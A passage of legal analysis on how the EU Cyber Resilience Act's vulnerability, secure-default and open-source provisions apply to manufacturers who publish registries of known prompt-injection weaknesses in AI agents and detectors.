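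Annex I also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A manufacturer that publishes a registry could therefore seem to be admitting that it is breaking the law. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, and prompt injection in an agent can easily fit that description. Read strictly, the requirement could keep almost every agent that reads outside text off the European market.

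That reading is probably too strict. The requirement applies on the basis of a risk assessment, and Annex II's duty to warn users would make little sense if products could have no remaining risks. Many registry entries also describe things a tool was never meant to do, and a prompt-injection filter isn't vulnerable just because it ignores stolen passwords. But the Act doesn't specify how to treat a known weakness that nobody can fully fix, so regulators or courts may have to decide.

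A manufacturer can't avoid the ban by keeping quiet, because the ban depends on whether it knows of the vulnerability, and the Act requires it to document vulnerabilities anyway. A registry entry can help the manufacturer's case by showing that it assessed the risk, limited the damage and warned users. An entry is a poor defense for a weakness that the manufacturer could easily fix, such as the permissive default in Microsoft's entry 9. If the Act applied to the toolkit, that default would be hard to reconcile with Annex I, which also requires a secure default configuration.

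The Act may not apply to the toolkit, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Foundations and similar organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, including having a cybersecurity policy and cooperating with the authorities. The exemption ends when a company builds a free detector into a product it sells. The company must then check that the detector doesn't compromise the product's security, and it can start by reading the detector's registry.
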